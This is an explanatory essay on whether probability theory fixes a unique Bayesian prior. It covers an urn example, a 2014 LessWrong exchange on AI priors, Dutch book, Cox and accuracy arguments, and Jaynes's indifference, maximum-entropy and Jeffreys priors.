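# Is there one correct prior, and would a principled theory of probability reveal it?

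## The question and where it comes from

Bayesian reasoning is a method for revising beliefs by calculation. A Bayesian reasoner gives each belief a *credence*, a number that measures how strongly they hold it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When they get new evidence, they update their credences using a rule named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. Astronomers and financial analysts use the rule to analyze data, and many philosophers take it as a general account of how evidence should bear on belief.

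To apply the rule, a reasoner must already have some credences before the evidence arrives, and these are the *prior*. People have long disagreed about where the prior should come from. Some Bayesians think that a given state of information fixes one right prior. Others think that a prior expresses somebody's judgement and that nobody can prove it correct. The dispute is about what, beyond internal consistency, makes one prior better than another, and philosophers call it the *problem of the priors*.

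A good enough theory of probability might settle by itself which prior is correct. Some people have a similar hope for related theories, that a principled account of cause and effect, or of uncertainty about mathematics, might contain everything a reasoner needs, even one with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to handle most intellectual tasks rather than one narrow kind. A small example with an urn shows why others doubt this.

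### Three reasoners and an urn

An urn holds white and black balls. Someone draws nine, and all are white. What is the chance that the tenth is white?

To answer, a reasoner needs a *probability function*, an assignment of numbers to the things that might happen, which here are the 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences of ten colours. The axioms of probability require that no sequence gets a negative number, that the numbers add up to 1, and that the probability of an event such as "the first nine are white" is the sum of the numbers given to the sequences in which it happens. Credences that obey these axioms are *coherent*.

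The probability of A given B is the probability of both together divided by the probability of B:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

*Conditionalization* is the policy of updating by this formula. On learning the evidence E and nothing else, the reasoner's new credence in a hypothesis H becomes the old P(H|E). The new credences are the *posterior*. A little algebra gives Bayes' theorem:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

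The factor P(E|H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to 1. "Prior" and "posterior" are relative to a particular piece of evidence, so the posterior after nine draws is the prior for the tenth.

Now take three people who watch the same nine draws.

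The inductive reasoner supposes that every draw has the same unknown chance f of coming up white, and spreads her credence evenly over all values of f between 0 and 1. The likelihood of nine whites is f^9, which averages to 1/10 over this uniform prior. The likelihood of ten whites is f^10, which averages to 1/11. After nine whites, the chance that the tenth ball is white is therefore 1/11 divided by 1/10, or 10/11. In general, after k whites in n draws, the chance of another white is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

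The coin-flip reasoner instead spreads his credence evenly over the 1,024 colour sequences. Nine whites rule out all but two, one ending in white and one ending in black. He gave these two the same probability to begin with, so his answer is 1/2, as it would have been after any other sequence of nine colours.

The card-counting reasoner knows that the urn started with ten white balls and ten black ones, and that drawn balls are not put back. As far as she knows, every order of drawing is equally likely. After nine white draws, the urn holds one white ball and ten black ones, so she gives a probability of 1/11 that the next ball is white.

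| | Inductive | Coin-flip | Card-counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ball white | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second ball white, after one white | 2/3 | 1/2 | 9/19 |
| Nine whites in a row, judged beforehand | 1/10 | 1/512 | 1/16,796 |
| Tenth ball white, after nine whites | 10/11 | 1/2 | 1/11 |

All three are coherent, conditionalize correctly, and assign the same probabilities to the first draw. But a prior also assigns probabilities to whole sequences of draws, and theirs differ. Those probabilities determine in advance what each of them will learn from anything they might see. The same run of white balls leads one of them to expect more white, leads another to expect less, and has no effect on the third.

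The draws can shift a person's credence among the three priors, but where she ends up also depends on how much credence she gave each prior at the start. The inductive reasoner gave the observed run of nine whites a probability of 1/10, which is about 51 times what the coin-flip reasoner gave it and about 1,680 times what the card-counting reasoner gave it. Suppose a newcomer starts with a credence of one third in each prior. After nine whites she has about 98% on the inductive prior, and she gives the tenth ball a 90% chance of being white. This is ordinary Bayesian practice, and it works, but the equal thirds are themselves a prior. Somebody who had watched ten white and ten black balls go into the urn might start at a million to one for the card-counting prior over the inductive one, and after nine whites would still favour the card-counting prior by nearly 600 to one.

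That last person has information that the newcomer lacks, which is a reason to be careful about what the example proves. According to *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes once described himself as a subjective-objective Bayesian. He was subjective in placing probability in the mind of whoever is uncertain, rather than in the urn, and objective in holding that two people with the same information ought to assign the same probabilities. The card-counting reasoner's different prior is consistent with this view, because she knows more about the urn.

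The answers of the other two are harder to explain away. Suppose both know only that the balls are white or black. She tried to be even-handed over the possible values of f and got 10/11, while he tried to be even-handed over the possible sequences and got 1/2. If there is one correct prior for their shared information, at least one of them has the wrong prior, and neither coherence nor conditionalization identifies which.

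### The exchange of 2014

The phrase "One True Prior" comes from a comment thread on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The thread is under Rob Bensinger's post "Solomonoff Cartesianism", part of a series on what he called naturalized induction. This is the problem of choosing sensible priors for an AI, given that the AI is itself a physical object made of the same stuff as the things it reasons about.

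In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) defined Cartesianism as the belief that one's own computations have no location in the world. In his next post, he accused Solomonoff induction, a scheme for predicting data, of Cartesianism. Its universal prior gives some weight to every computer program and more weight to shorter ones. Bensinger argued that the scheme would not adequately define ideal reasoning even for someone with unlimited computing power. He continued the argument in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), posted on 18 March, four weeks after *Bridge Collapse*, so the thread began during those four weeks.

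In the comments, a defender of updateless decision theory suggested that it already dealt with much of the trouble. The theory tells an agent to use its prior to choose the best overall plan from possible observations to actions, and then to follow that plan whatever it observes. A sceptic answered that this might solve one part of the problem and leave the others open. The agent would still need to know which universes to consider and with what prior, how to identify the processes in a universe that carry out the same computation as itself, and how to reason with a picture of the world much smaller than the world, without simulating every atom.

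The defender agreed that the prior over universes was an unsolved problem. Multilevel reasoning, which means thinking about physical laws and high-level objects like tables in one connected way, was also unsolved. The defender was more hopeful about this second problem, because a principled approach to *logical uncertainty* might solve it without further work.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, someone can know the definition of pi without knowing its trillionth digit. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because a coherent reasoner gives every logical truth a credence of 1, and the correct digit follows from the definition. The defender might connect this with tables because facts about a table follow, at least in principle, from facts about its atoms, but nobody can do the derivation. Someone who could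 reason well about consequences they hadn't derived might then reason well about the table too.

The sceptic found the suggestion suspicious, and replied that this was like expecting a principled theory of probability to yield the One True Prior, or a principled approach to causal models to yield AGI. (A causal model is a graph of causes and effects, with rules for computing what an intervention would do.) The sceptic was using the One True Prior as an example of something one should *not* expect, and capitalised it to make the idea sound a little absurd. Neither party claimed that probability theory would reveal a correct prior.

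The sceptic went on to say what a principled theory of logical uncertainty would probably be like:

1. It would resemble the core of probability theory, and a lot would remain to be filled in before anyone had a working model of the world.
2. Like probability theory, it would be too expensive to compute.
3. A further principled theory would therefore have to sit on top of it, one of *bounded* logical uncertainty, for reasoners with limited time and memory.
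4. Even then, some new idea comparable to causal models or to a particular prior would be necessary to get what the sceptic called multi-level maps of a single-level territory.

The fourth item uses a metaphor popular on the forum, in which beliefs are a map and the world is the territory. In this view, physics has only one level, that of fundamental particles and laws, but a useful map of the world has many levels and includes molecules, tables and economies.

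The sceptic offered these as expectations, the last three only as plausible, and derived none of them. The two analogies that support them differ in strength. The comparison with causal models had some evidence behind it, since by 2014 researchers had had a well-developed theory of them for more than a decade and nobody had used it to build an AGI. The comparison with the prior assumes that probability theory leaves the prior open, which a follower of Jaynes could reject. The predictions can now be checked against logical induction, a detailed theory of logical uncertainty that researchers have produced since the spring of 2014.

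The analogies reflected a disagreement about what counts as solving a problem. The defender held that a problem is as good as solved if it reduces to another that has to be solved anyway. The sceptic did not count that as a solution, and thought that at most "one aspect of one aspect" of a large problem had been moved into a different unsolved problem. The post's author sided with the sceptic and proposed that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier than the separate ones or the merger brings real insight. By that test, saying that the right prior will come with the right theory of probability is not progress until somebody shows how.

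The defender also asked whether solving the whole list would be most of the work of building an AGI. The sceptic thought it would be a small part. Others in the field had been far more optimistic about formal theory, so the sceptic was attacking a view that people held. *The Problem with AIXI* records that researchers working on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent built on the universal prior, had described it as an optimal and universal mathematical solution to the AGI problem.

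### A calculus and its inputs

The sceptic's comparison relies on the distinction between a calculus and its inputs. A *calculus* is a set of rules for getting from some credences or assumptions to others. Its *inputs* are whatever the rules need but do not produce. In the urn example already given, the axioms and conditionalization are the calculus, and the three priors are inputs that lead to three different answers. In deductive logic, likewise, a valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion, but logicians do not expect the rules of validity to supply the premises.

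The other theories in the exchange can be divided the same way. A theory of causality has rules for computing from a causal graph what would happen if someone intervened, and one can ask whether those rules also determine the graph. A theory of logical uncertainty has rules for revising credences in unproved mathematical sentences, and one can ask how much the choice of starting credences matters.

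However, whether the prior is an input depends on what one counts as part of the calculus. If a principled theory of probability consists only of the axioms and conditionalization, the urn example shows that it doesn't single out one prior, since all three reasoners satisfy both. But Jaynes and others have proposed further principles, such as that equal ignorance calls for equal probabilities or that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence. If such a principle were strong enough, the theory would determine the prior. The dispute is then about the added principle. One question is whether it really singles out one prior or needs some further choice, as the inductive and coin-flip reasoners needed to choose what to be even-handed about. The other is whether it is a requirement of rationality or one more assumption about what the world is like.

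## The view that probability theory fixes coherence and leaves the prior open

On a common view, probability theory offers no solution to the problem of the priors, and this is not a defect. On this view, credences must obey the axioms and change by conditionalization as evidence comes in, but any prior that obeys the axioms is a permissible place to start. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls this the "Bayesian establishment view" and traces it to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage. The philosopher Colin Howson wrote its classic defence, *Hume's Problem* (2000).

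Ramsey was arguing against John Maynard Keynes, who claimed in 1921 that a logical relation holds between any body of evidence and any conclusion, and that this relation fixes how strongly one may believe the conclusion. If Keynes was right, there is in effect one correct prior. Ramsey objected that there do not seem to be any such relations, as de Canson recounts in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* (2025). He proposed instead a theory of consistency for partial beliefs.

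The case for this view rests on three derivations of the probability axioms. They start from quite different premises, about bets, rules for plausible reasoning, and closeness to the truth, and all reach the same axioms, but none of them yields a particular prior.

### Bets

Ramsey and de Finetti tied credence to betting. A person whose credence in a claim is q treats $q as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that are each fair by a person's own credences but together guarantee that person a loss.

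The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes someone with a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. Suppose the claim is that it will rain. A bookie sells her one ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't, for a total of $1.02. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses two cents whether or not it rains.

| | Ticket on rain | Ticket on no rain | Total |
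|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | +$0.49 | −$0.51 | −$0.02 |
| It stays dry | −$0.51 | +$0.49 | −$0.02 |

If her credences had added up to 0.98, the bookie would have bought the tickets from her instead. Similar bets exploit violations of the other axioms. For example, someone whose credence in a tautology is below 1 will accept less than a dollar for a ticket that is certain to pay a dollar. The *Dutch book theorem* is the general result that, for any credences that violate the axioms, there is a set of bets at the corresponding prices that guarantees a loss.

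This would be a poor reason to obey the axioms if people who obeyed them could lose in the same way. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that they can't. Suppose a person's credences are probabilities and she buys a ticket at her fair price, $q. By her credences, she gains $(1 − q) with probability q and loses $q with probability 1 − q, so her average gain is zero. The average gain from any finite package of such bets is the sum of the separate averages, so it is also zero. A package that lost money in every possible case would have a negative average, so no such package exists.

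The weak premise is the link between credence and betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookie. Alan Hájek noticed a further problem, which he called the Czech book. If the bookie takes the other side of each bet, the incoherent person is guaranteed a gain. Hájek repairs the argument by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Coherent people can then make sure gains too, for example by paying 90 cents for a bet that is certain to return a dollar, but only incoherent people are open to sure losses.

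Ramsey and de Finetti saw incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and on that reading the bookie merely illustrates it. The woman in the example values a guaranteed dollar at $1.02 when it comes as two tickets, which is a mistake even if nobody exploits it. David Lewis later devised a Dutch book argument for conditionalization. According to *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), it aims to show that a person ought to plan to update by that rule.

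### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox wanted to derive the axioms of probability without appealing to monetary bets. He assumed that a single number can represent how plausible a claim is, given some information. He also assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B, and that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A.

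Call the function in the first rule F. There are two ways to work out the plausibility of "A and B and C", since one can combine A with B first or B with C first, and the results have to agree. F must therefore be associative:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

If this holds for all numbers x, y and z, and F is well behaved, then one can relabel the plausibilities so that F becomes multiplication. The rule for "not A" then makes the relabelled plausibilities of A and "not A" add up to 1, after a further change of scale if necessary. Cox concluded that any system of plausibilities that obeys his rules is a system of probabilities, possibly on a different scale.

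This proof has a gap. Halpern (2011), in *A Counter Example to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (first published in the 1990s), showed that the theorem fails in finite domains. With finitely many possibilities, only finitely many plausibilities arise, and the agreement between the two calculations constrains F only at those values. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) explains how the counterexample relies on this. Halpern's F is associative for every triple of plausibilities that arises from conditioning on A, B and C in turn, but not for all the other triples that the relabelling requires.

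People have repaired the theorem in several ways, each with some drawback. One is to assume so many possibilities that the plausibilities come arbitrarily close to every value. That requires an infinite domain, and Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, objects that many domains of interest in AI are finite. Another is to assume that F is associative everywhere. Snow (1998), in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, pointed out that Cox had assumed this. Halpern conceded that he had, but still thought the assumption "rather strong". The 2015 paper adds an axiom that blocks the counterexample, while *The Cox Theorem* takes a different approach that requires neither continuity nor associativity.

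Cox's argument therefore depends on more than common sense about plausibility. Even a perfect version would give only the rules for combining plausibilities and would not determine how plausible rain is. However, Kevin Van Horn has since proved a theorem in Cox's tradition that is meant to determine the plausibilities themselves as well.

### Accuracy

The philosopher James Joyce published a third argument in 1998. Its premise is that credences should be accurate, so a credence is better the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false. A common measure of inaccuracy is the *Brier score*, the sum of the squared distances from these values. For credences x in H and y in not-H, the penalty is (1 − x)² + y² if H is true and x² + (1 − y)² if H is false.

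Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.9 in H and 0.3 in not-H, which add up to 1.2. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives the coherent pair 0.8 and 0.2.

| | Penalty if H is true | Penalty if H is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 | 0.81 + 0.49 = 1.30 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |

The coherent pair's penalty is 0.02 lower whether H is true or false, so it *accuracy-dominates* the incoherent pair. Every incoherent pair is dominated in this way. If the two credences miss a total of 1 by d, correcting each by d/2 reduces the penalty by d²/2 in both cases. The coherent pairs lie on the line between the two possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and moving to the nearest point on that line from anywhere off it brings the pair closer to both ends.

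A pair already on the line can't be improved in this way, because moving it towards one end moves it away from the other. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 whether or not H is true, which is much worse than 0.8 and 0.2 would score if H is true and much better if H is false. The forecaster doesn't know whether H is true, and so doesn't know which pair is better.

The argument depends on the choice of score. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the distances from the truth rather than the sum of their squares. In a race between three horses, a credence of 1/3 in each then gets a penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 whichever horse wins, while credences of zero in all three, which are incoherent, get a penalty of only 1. Defenders of the argument therefore need a reason to prefer scores like Brier's, and the argument is circular if their reason is that such scores reward coherence. Joyce tried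 to justify his conditions on the score independently, but philosophers still dispute how well he succeeded.

### What survives the tests

Each of these arguments is open to doubt, but every probability function meets the standards of all three. No finite set of bets at its odds guarantees a loss, it obeys Cox's rules, and no rival has a better Brier score in every case.

If there are n possible worlds, a prior consists of n non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Any n − 1 of them determine the last, so the permissible priors form a set with n − 1 dimensions: a line segment for two worlds, a triangle for three, and a 1,023-dimensional figure for ten draws from the urn. An assignment of numbers to the worlds passes the three tests if and only if it belongs to this set.

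The converse results are the best argument for the view. They show that a person with a strange but coherent prior is not making a milder version of the incoherent person's mistake. Criticizing that person therefore requires a premise about something other than consistency, and the known arguments for coherence can't be strengthened to pick out a prior without one.

Savage's approach also leaves the prior open. He proved that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, the person acts as if maximizing expected utility with some probability function. The preferences determine this function uniquely, but someone with different preferences can satisfy the same axioms with a different prior.

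### What further norms add

Many Bayesians accept some further requirements. These do cut down the set of permissible priors, though not to a single one.

*Regularity* forbids a credence of 0 in any live possibility. *Rationality of Belief* shows what can happen without it, using the example of a graduate student who assigns probability 1 to being among the best economists in the world. He fails his preliminary exams and updates by Bayes' rule, but he remains certain, because the hypothesis that he is not among the best started at 0 and stays there. Regularity rules out his prior, but it allows a student to start with odds of a million to one on his own greatness. If each failed exam is a hundred times as likely for an ordinary student as for a great one, this second student needs three failures before he thinks it an even chance that he is ordinary. In the geometric picture, regularity removes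 only the edges of the figure and leaves the whole interior. When there is a continuum of possibilities, such as all the values an unknown bias could take, no ordinary probability function can be regular.

David Lewis's Principal Principle ties credence to objective chance. If all someone knows about the next toss is that the coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, their credence in heads should be 0.7. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* describes a Dutch book argument for this norm too. The principle constrains credences, but it doesn't settle how likely each possible chance is. If the coin's chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, and someone has credence w that it is 0.7, their credence in heads must be 0.3 + 0.4w, which can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on w.

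The norm with the most interesting mathematics is *exchangeability*. A prior over a series of draws is exchangeable if the order doesn't matter, so that white-white-black has the same probability as black-white-white. De Finetti proved that if a prior is exchangeable over an endless series of draws, it must be a mixture of biases. The probability of any particular sequence with k whites in n draws has the form

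P(sequence) = ∫ f^k (1 − f)^(n−k) dμ(f)

This is the probability of the sequence for a fixed chance f of white, averaged over all values of f with weights μ. The rough idea of the proof is that, if order is irrelevant, all that matters about a long series is how many whites it contains. Seeing the first few results is then like drawing without replacement from an urn with an unknown proportion of white balls. As the series gets longer the urn gets bigger, removing a few balls matters less and less, and the unknown proportion plays the part of f. (The condition that the series is endless is necessary. The card-counting prior is exchangeable over its twenty balls, but it is not a mixture of biases.)

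De Finetti liked this result because it makes sense of talk about an "unknown chance" without supposing that chances exist. A reasoner who merely judges the order irrelevant will behave as if there were a fixed bias to learn. But the theorem leaves μ free, and μ determines how fast the reasoner learns. One convenient family of weights gives a probability of (k + a)/(n + 2a) to another white after k whites in n draws, where a can be any positive number. Every prior in this family is exchangeable, yet after nine whites in a row the probability of another is 91% if a = 1, 52% if a = 100, and 99.9% if a = 0.01. De Finetti also regarded exchangeability itself as a judgement about the case at hand. Somebody forecasting the weather would have no reason to make that judgement, because the order of the days plainly matters.

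### Howson's analogy with logic

Howson argued that nobody should have expected anything else, since deductive logic doesn't supply its own premises either. In his analogy, the prior plays the part of the premises, conditionalization is the rule of inference and the posterior is the conclusion. As he put it in a passage that de Canson quotes, "you must put synthetic judgments in to get synthetic judgments out". (A synthetic judgement is one whose truth depends on what the world is like.)

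Howson thought this was enough to solve David Hume's problem of induction, the problem of what justifies inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. In his view, we can justify such an inference by showing that it is sound given the prior, without showing that the prior is right. Sterkenburg similarly says that the prior expresses a reasoner's inductive assumptions, which suit some circumstances and not others, and which nobody can justify absolutely.

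The obvious worry about leaving the prior open is that any conduct could then count as rational. Albert (1996) proved a theorem to this effect in *Bayesian learning and expectations formation*, and published it as a book chapter in 2001. He showed that in a universe that has infinitely many moments but is finite at each of them, every betting strategy is rational under some prior. He concluded that Bayesianism excludes no conduct and is "useless as a normative theory".

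Any rule for guessing the next colour from the colours so far can be built into a coherent prior. One such rule is "guess white if the number of whites so far is prime, and otherwise guess black". Suppose a prior always gives the rule's guess a 90% chance of being right. Multiplying the chances of the successive colours gives the probability of each sequence. The probabilities of all sequences of any given length are positive and add up to 1, so the prior is coherent and even regular. Someone who starts with this prior and conditionalizes perfectly will follow the prime-number rule forever.

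Howson's defenders can accept all this and deny that it makes the theory useless. In deductive logic too, any conclusion follows from some set of premises, yet logic is useful because people state their premises and can then be wrong about what follows. Zambrano (2004) made a related point about economics in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*. An observer who knows nothing about a person's beliefs or payoffs can fit any series of actions to the theory, but how much the theory predicts depends on what the observer knows. The same applies to a doctor who accepts that 1% of her patients have a disease, that a test detects 90% of cases, and that it gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people. If she puts the chance that a patient with a positive result is ill at 90%, others can show that she is mistaken without knowing the correct prior, because her own numbers imply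 about 9%.

This reply seems right as far as it goes, but the analogy with logic is weaker than it looks. People can usually check the premises of a deductive argument in another way, such as by observation. A prior over everything a person can conceive of already includes their views on what observations would show, so they have no independent way to check it. Some Bayesians would rather answer Albert by restricting the permissible priors. A commenter in *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism*, a LessWrong thread about a later paper of his, replied that Albert seemed to be addressing only subjective Bayesianism, which allows any prior. Restricting priors may save Bayesianism from his objection, but it abandons the position Howson was defending. Others hope that enough shared evidence will make people's beliefs converge whatever priors they start with.

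De Canson's criticism goes deeper, because she questions whether one can justify conditionalization while remaining neutral about the prior. She distinguishes two versions of the rule:

- **Wide scope:** a person ought to see to it that, if they have this prior, they adopt the matching posterior on learning the evidence.
- **Narrow scope:** if a person has this prior, they ought to adopt the matching posterior on learning the evidence.

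Suppose a gambler's prior makes black more likely after a run of whites, for no good reason, and he has just seen nine whites. On the narrow-scope version he ought to expect black, whereas on the wide-scope version he ought either to expect black or to give up his prior. According to de Canson, Howson needs the narrow-scope version because he wants a rule that determines what people should believe next from the beliefs they actually have.

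But conditionalization is conservative. It keeps as much of a person's old outlook as the new evidence permits, and de Canson asks why anyone should keep an outlook that has nothing to recommend it. The main argument for the narrow version, by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, illustrates the difficulty. They proved that conditionalizing maximizes expected accuracy, as calculated from the person's own prior. If the gambler's prior has no authority, his posterior gains none from scoring best when judged by that prior. Howson wanted to justify the inference without justifying the starting point, and de Canson concludes that this can't be done.

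A defender could reply that the gambler regards his credences as his best estimates, not as prejudices, and that he has nothing better to reason with. De Canson anticipates something like this reply, drawing on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that inquiry has to begin from the beliefs one already has. This reply explains why the gambler *will* use his prior, but not why he ought to, since every superstitious person regards his own superstitions in the same way.

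The better reply is to retreat to the wide-scope version, which some Dutch book and accuracy arguments support directly. The analogy with logic even favours this version. Someone who believes that all swans are white, and then sees a black one, is under no logical obligation to believe that the bird is white. Logic only rules out keeping the generalization while denying that the bird is white, and he would do better to give up the generalization. Sterkenburg notes that Howson himself did not count updating by conditionalization among the core principles of Bayesianism, so he might not have minded the retreat much. But he would lose his solution to Hume's problem, because a rule that the gambler can satisfy by changing his prior no longer determines what he should expect from the next ball.

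Ramsey never claimed that solution. De Canson points out that Ramsey thought it meaningless to ask whether a person's initial credences were justified, and did not believe that conditionalization could be a logic of discovery. He proposed to judge habits of reasoning by whether they mostly lead to true beliefs, and he favoured the habit of matching credences to observed frequencies. That habit has an excellent record, but expecting it to keep working because it has worked so far is an inductive inference, which on the Bayesian account requires a prior.

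## The view that symmetry and information fix the prior

Jaynes accepted everything that Ramsey and de Finetti required of credences, and added that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap held versions of this view, and each proposed a way to derive the prior from the information.

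The view is attractive because the alternative looks arbitrary. Suppose two doctors with the same training read the same file, and one puts the chance of a tumour at 10% while the other puts it at 60%. If nothing they know accounts for the difference, it must come from temperament or habit, neither of which is evidence about the patient.

Jaynes turned this thought into a rule for an imaginary reasoning robot. If the robot has the same knowledge in two problems, apart from the labels on the propositions, it must assign the same plausibilities in both. Suppose the robot knows only that a coin has two sides, A and B, and it gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. Swapping the names doesn't change what it knows, so it must again give 0.7 to the side called A. But that side used to be called B, and the robot gave it 0.3. Only giving each side 1/2 avoids the conflict. On this account, equal probabilities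 follow from a kind of consistency, which subjective Bayesians already value, rather than from a belief that the coin is fair.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, endorsed Jaynes's view in 2008 in *Probability is Subjectively Objective*. He imagined a lottery with a hundred million tickets and a buyer whose prior gives his own ticket a 90% chance of winning. The buyer can be coherent, but Yudkowsky insisted that the right answer is one in a hundred million. He also wrote that people can judge the buyer's prior only by using their own, and that the buyer will judge theirs just as confidently. This explains why a person's own prior seems objective to them, but it doesn't provide the procedure Jaynes wanted for deriving the prior from the information.

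### Indifference and the cube factory

The oldest procedure is Laplace's. He defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible cases, provided we have no reason to expect one case more than another. Keynes later called this the *principle of indifference*. It works well for dice and cards, where everyone agrees what the cases are.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen described a case in which symmetry and information don't fix the prior. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long, and nobody knows anything else about their sizes. Indifference over side length gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre. Such a cube has faces of at most 1/4 of a square metre, so indifference over face area gives 1/4. Its volume is at most 1/8 of a cubic metre, so indifference over volume gives 1/8. In general,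 indifference over the side raised to the power p gives (1/2)^p, and a suitable p will produce any answer between 0 and 1.

### Jaynes's transformation groups

Jaynes responded by applying indifference to *problems* rather than to cases. His method is to identify the changes that would turn a problem into another about which we know just as much, and then look for a prior that those changes leave unchanged. Mathematicians call such a set of changes a transformation group.

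Someone who knows nothing about the size of a cube knows equally little whether they measure in metres or in feet. Let g(s) be the prior density for a side of length s. If multiplying all the lengths by a constant c must leave the prior unchanged, then

g(s) = c × g(cs)

for every positive c. Setting s = 1 gives g(c) = g(1)/c, so the density must be proportional to 1/s. The same calculation for face area A gives a density proportional to 1/A, and converting one density into the other shows that they are the same prior. The three answers from the cube factory therefore no longer conflict.

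The total area under 1/s between 0 and 1 is infinite, so one can't rescale this prior to add up to 1. Statisticians often use such *improper* priors anyway, because the posterior may be proper once the data are in, but here there are no data. One could set a minimum size, but the answer would then depend on it. If the sides run from 1 centimetre to 1 metre, the chance of a side of at most half a metre is 85%, and if they start at 1 millimetre it is 90%. As the minimum shrinks to zero, the answer approaches 1. The one-metre maximum is also a problem, because it is information about size, which a prior that treats all scales alike leaves out.

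Jaynes had more success with Joseph Bertrand's puzzle about a chord drawn at random across a circle. Different ways of choosing the chord "at random" give a probability of 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4 that it is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. Jaynes observed that the puzzle doesn't give the circle's exact position, so a small shift of the circle should make no difference. Only the answer 1/2 meets this condition. He called a problem "well-posed" when its symmetries determine a unique answer.

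Symmetry arguments also depend on what the description includes. A real coin can land on its edge. If someone knows only that there are three possible outcomes, the argument about swapping labels gives each a probability of 1/3, which is a ridiculous forecast. The natural defence is that people also know that coins are thin. That seems right, and it makes the method useful for exposing hidden assumptions. But it also means that the method can give a bad prior when the reasoner forgets to include a relevant fact.

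### Maximum entropy

Sometimes the information is an average. Jaynes's best-known example is a die whose average roll is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. Many sets of probabilities for the six faces have this average. He proposed choosing the one with the greatest *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₆ ln p₆)

Without any constraint, H is greatest when all six probabilities are equal. With a fixed average, H is greatest when p_i is proportional to x^i for some number x, so each face is x times as probable as the one before it. For an average of 4.5, x is about 1.45.

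| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.7% |

A die that lands on 4 half the time and on 5 half the time would also average 4.5. Jaynes would object that this assumes far more than we know from the average. A counting argument supports this objection. For a long series of N rolls, the number of sequences with given frequencies grows roughly like e^(NH). In 1,000 rolls, sequences with the table's frequencies outnumber those split evenly between 4s and 5s by a factor of more than 10^390.

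The argument is impressive, but it assumes that every sequence of rolls is initially equally likely. The coin-flip reasoner with the urn made the same assumption about sequences of colours, and so learned nothing from nine white balls.

The entropy rule also conflicts with conditionalization. A commenter on *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* recommends a criticism by Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony, which the die illustrates. Before learning the average, the robot gives each face 1/6, so it gives "3 or 4" a probability of 1/3. When it learns that the average is 4.5, it lowers this to 28%. The entropy rule gives "3 or 4" less than 1/3 for every average except 3.5. But if the robot will learn the average and conditionalize on it, its present credence must equal the mean of its possible future credences, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. That mean can be 1/3 only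 if the robot is already certain that the average will be 3.5.

A defender can reply that the average is a constraint the robot uses when it sets up its prior, not an event to conditionalize on. This removes the contradiction, but the theory now has two ways of taking in information and needs a further rule about when to use each.

### The Jeffreys prior

Jeffreys wanted a rule that gives the same prior however one describes the unknown quantity. He started from the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes when the unknown changes slightly.

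For one toss of a coin with chance f of heads, the logarithm of the likelihood is ln f for heads and ln(1 − f) for tails. Their slopes are 1/f and −1/(1 − f). The Fisher information is the average of the squared slope:

I(f) = f × (1/f)² + (1 − f) × (1/(1 − f))² = 1/(f(1 − f))

Jeffreys took the prior density to be proportional to 1/√(f(1 − f)), the square root of the Fisher information. This square root transforms in the same way as a probability density when the parameter is changed, so somebody who applies the recipe to f² instead of f gets the same prior in a different notation. The uniform prior lacks this property, since a prior that is uniform over f is not uniform over f².

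This prior is the case a = 1/2 of the (k + a)/(n + 2a) family already described, and the uniform prior is the case a = 1. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed the limiting case a = 0, which is improper.

| Prior | Value of a | After one success in one trial | After nine in nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 2/3 | 10/11 |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 3/4 | 19/20 |
| Haldane | 0 | 1 | 1 |

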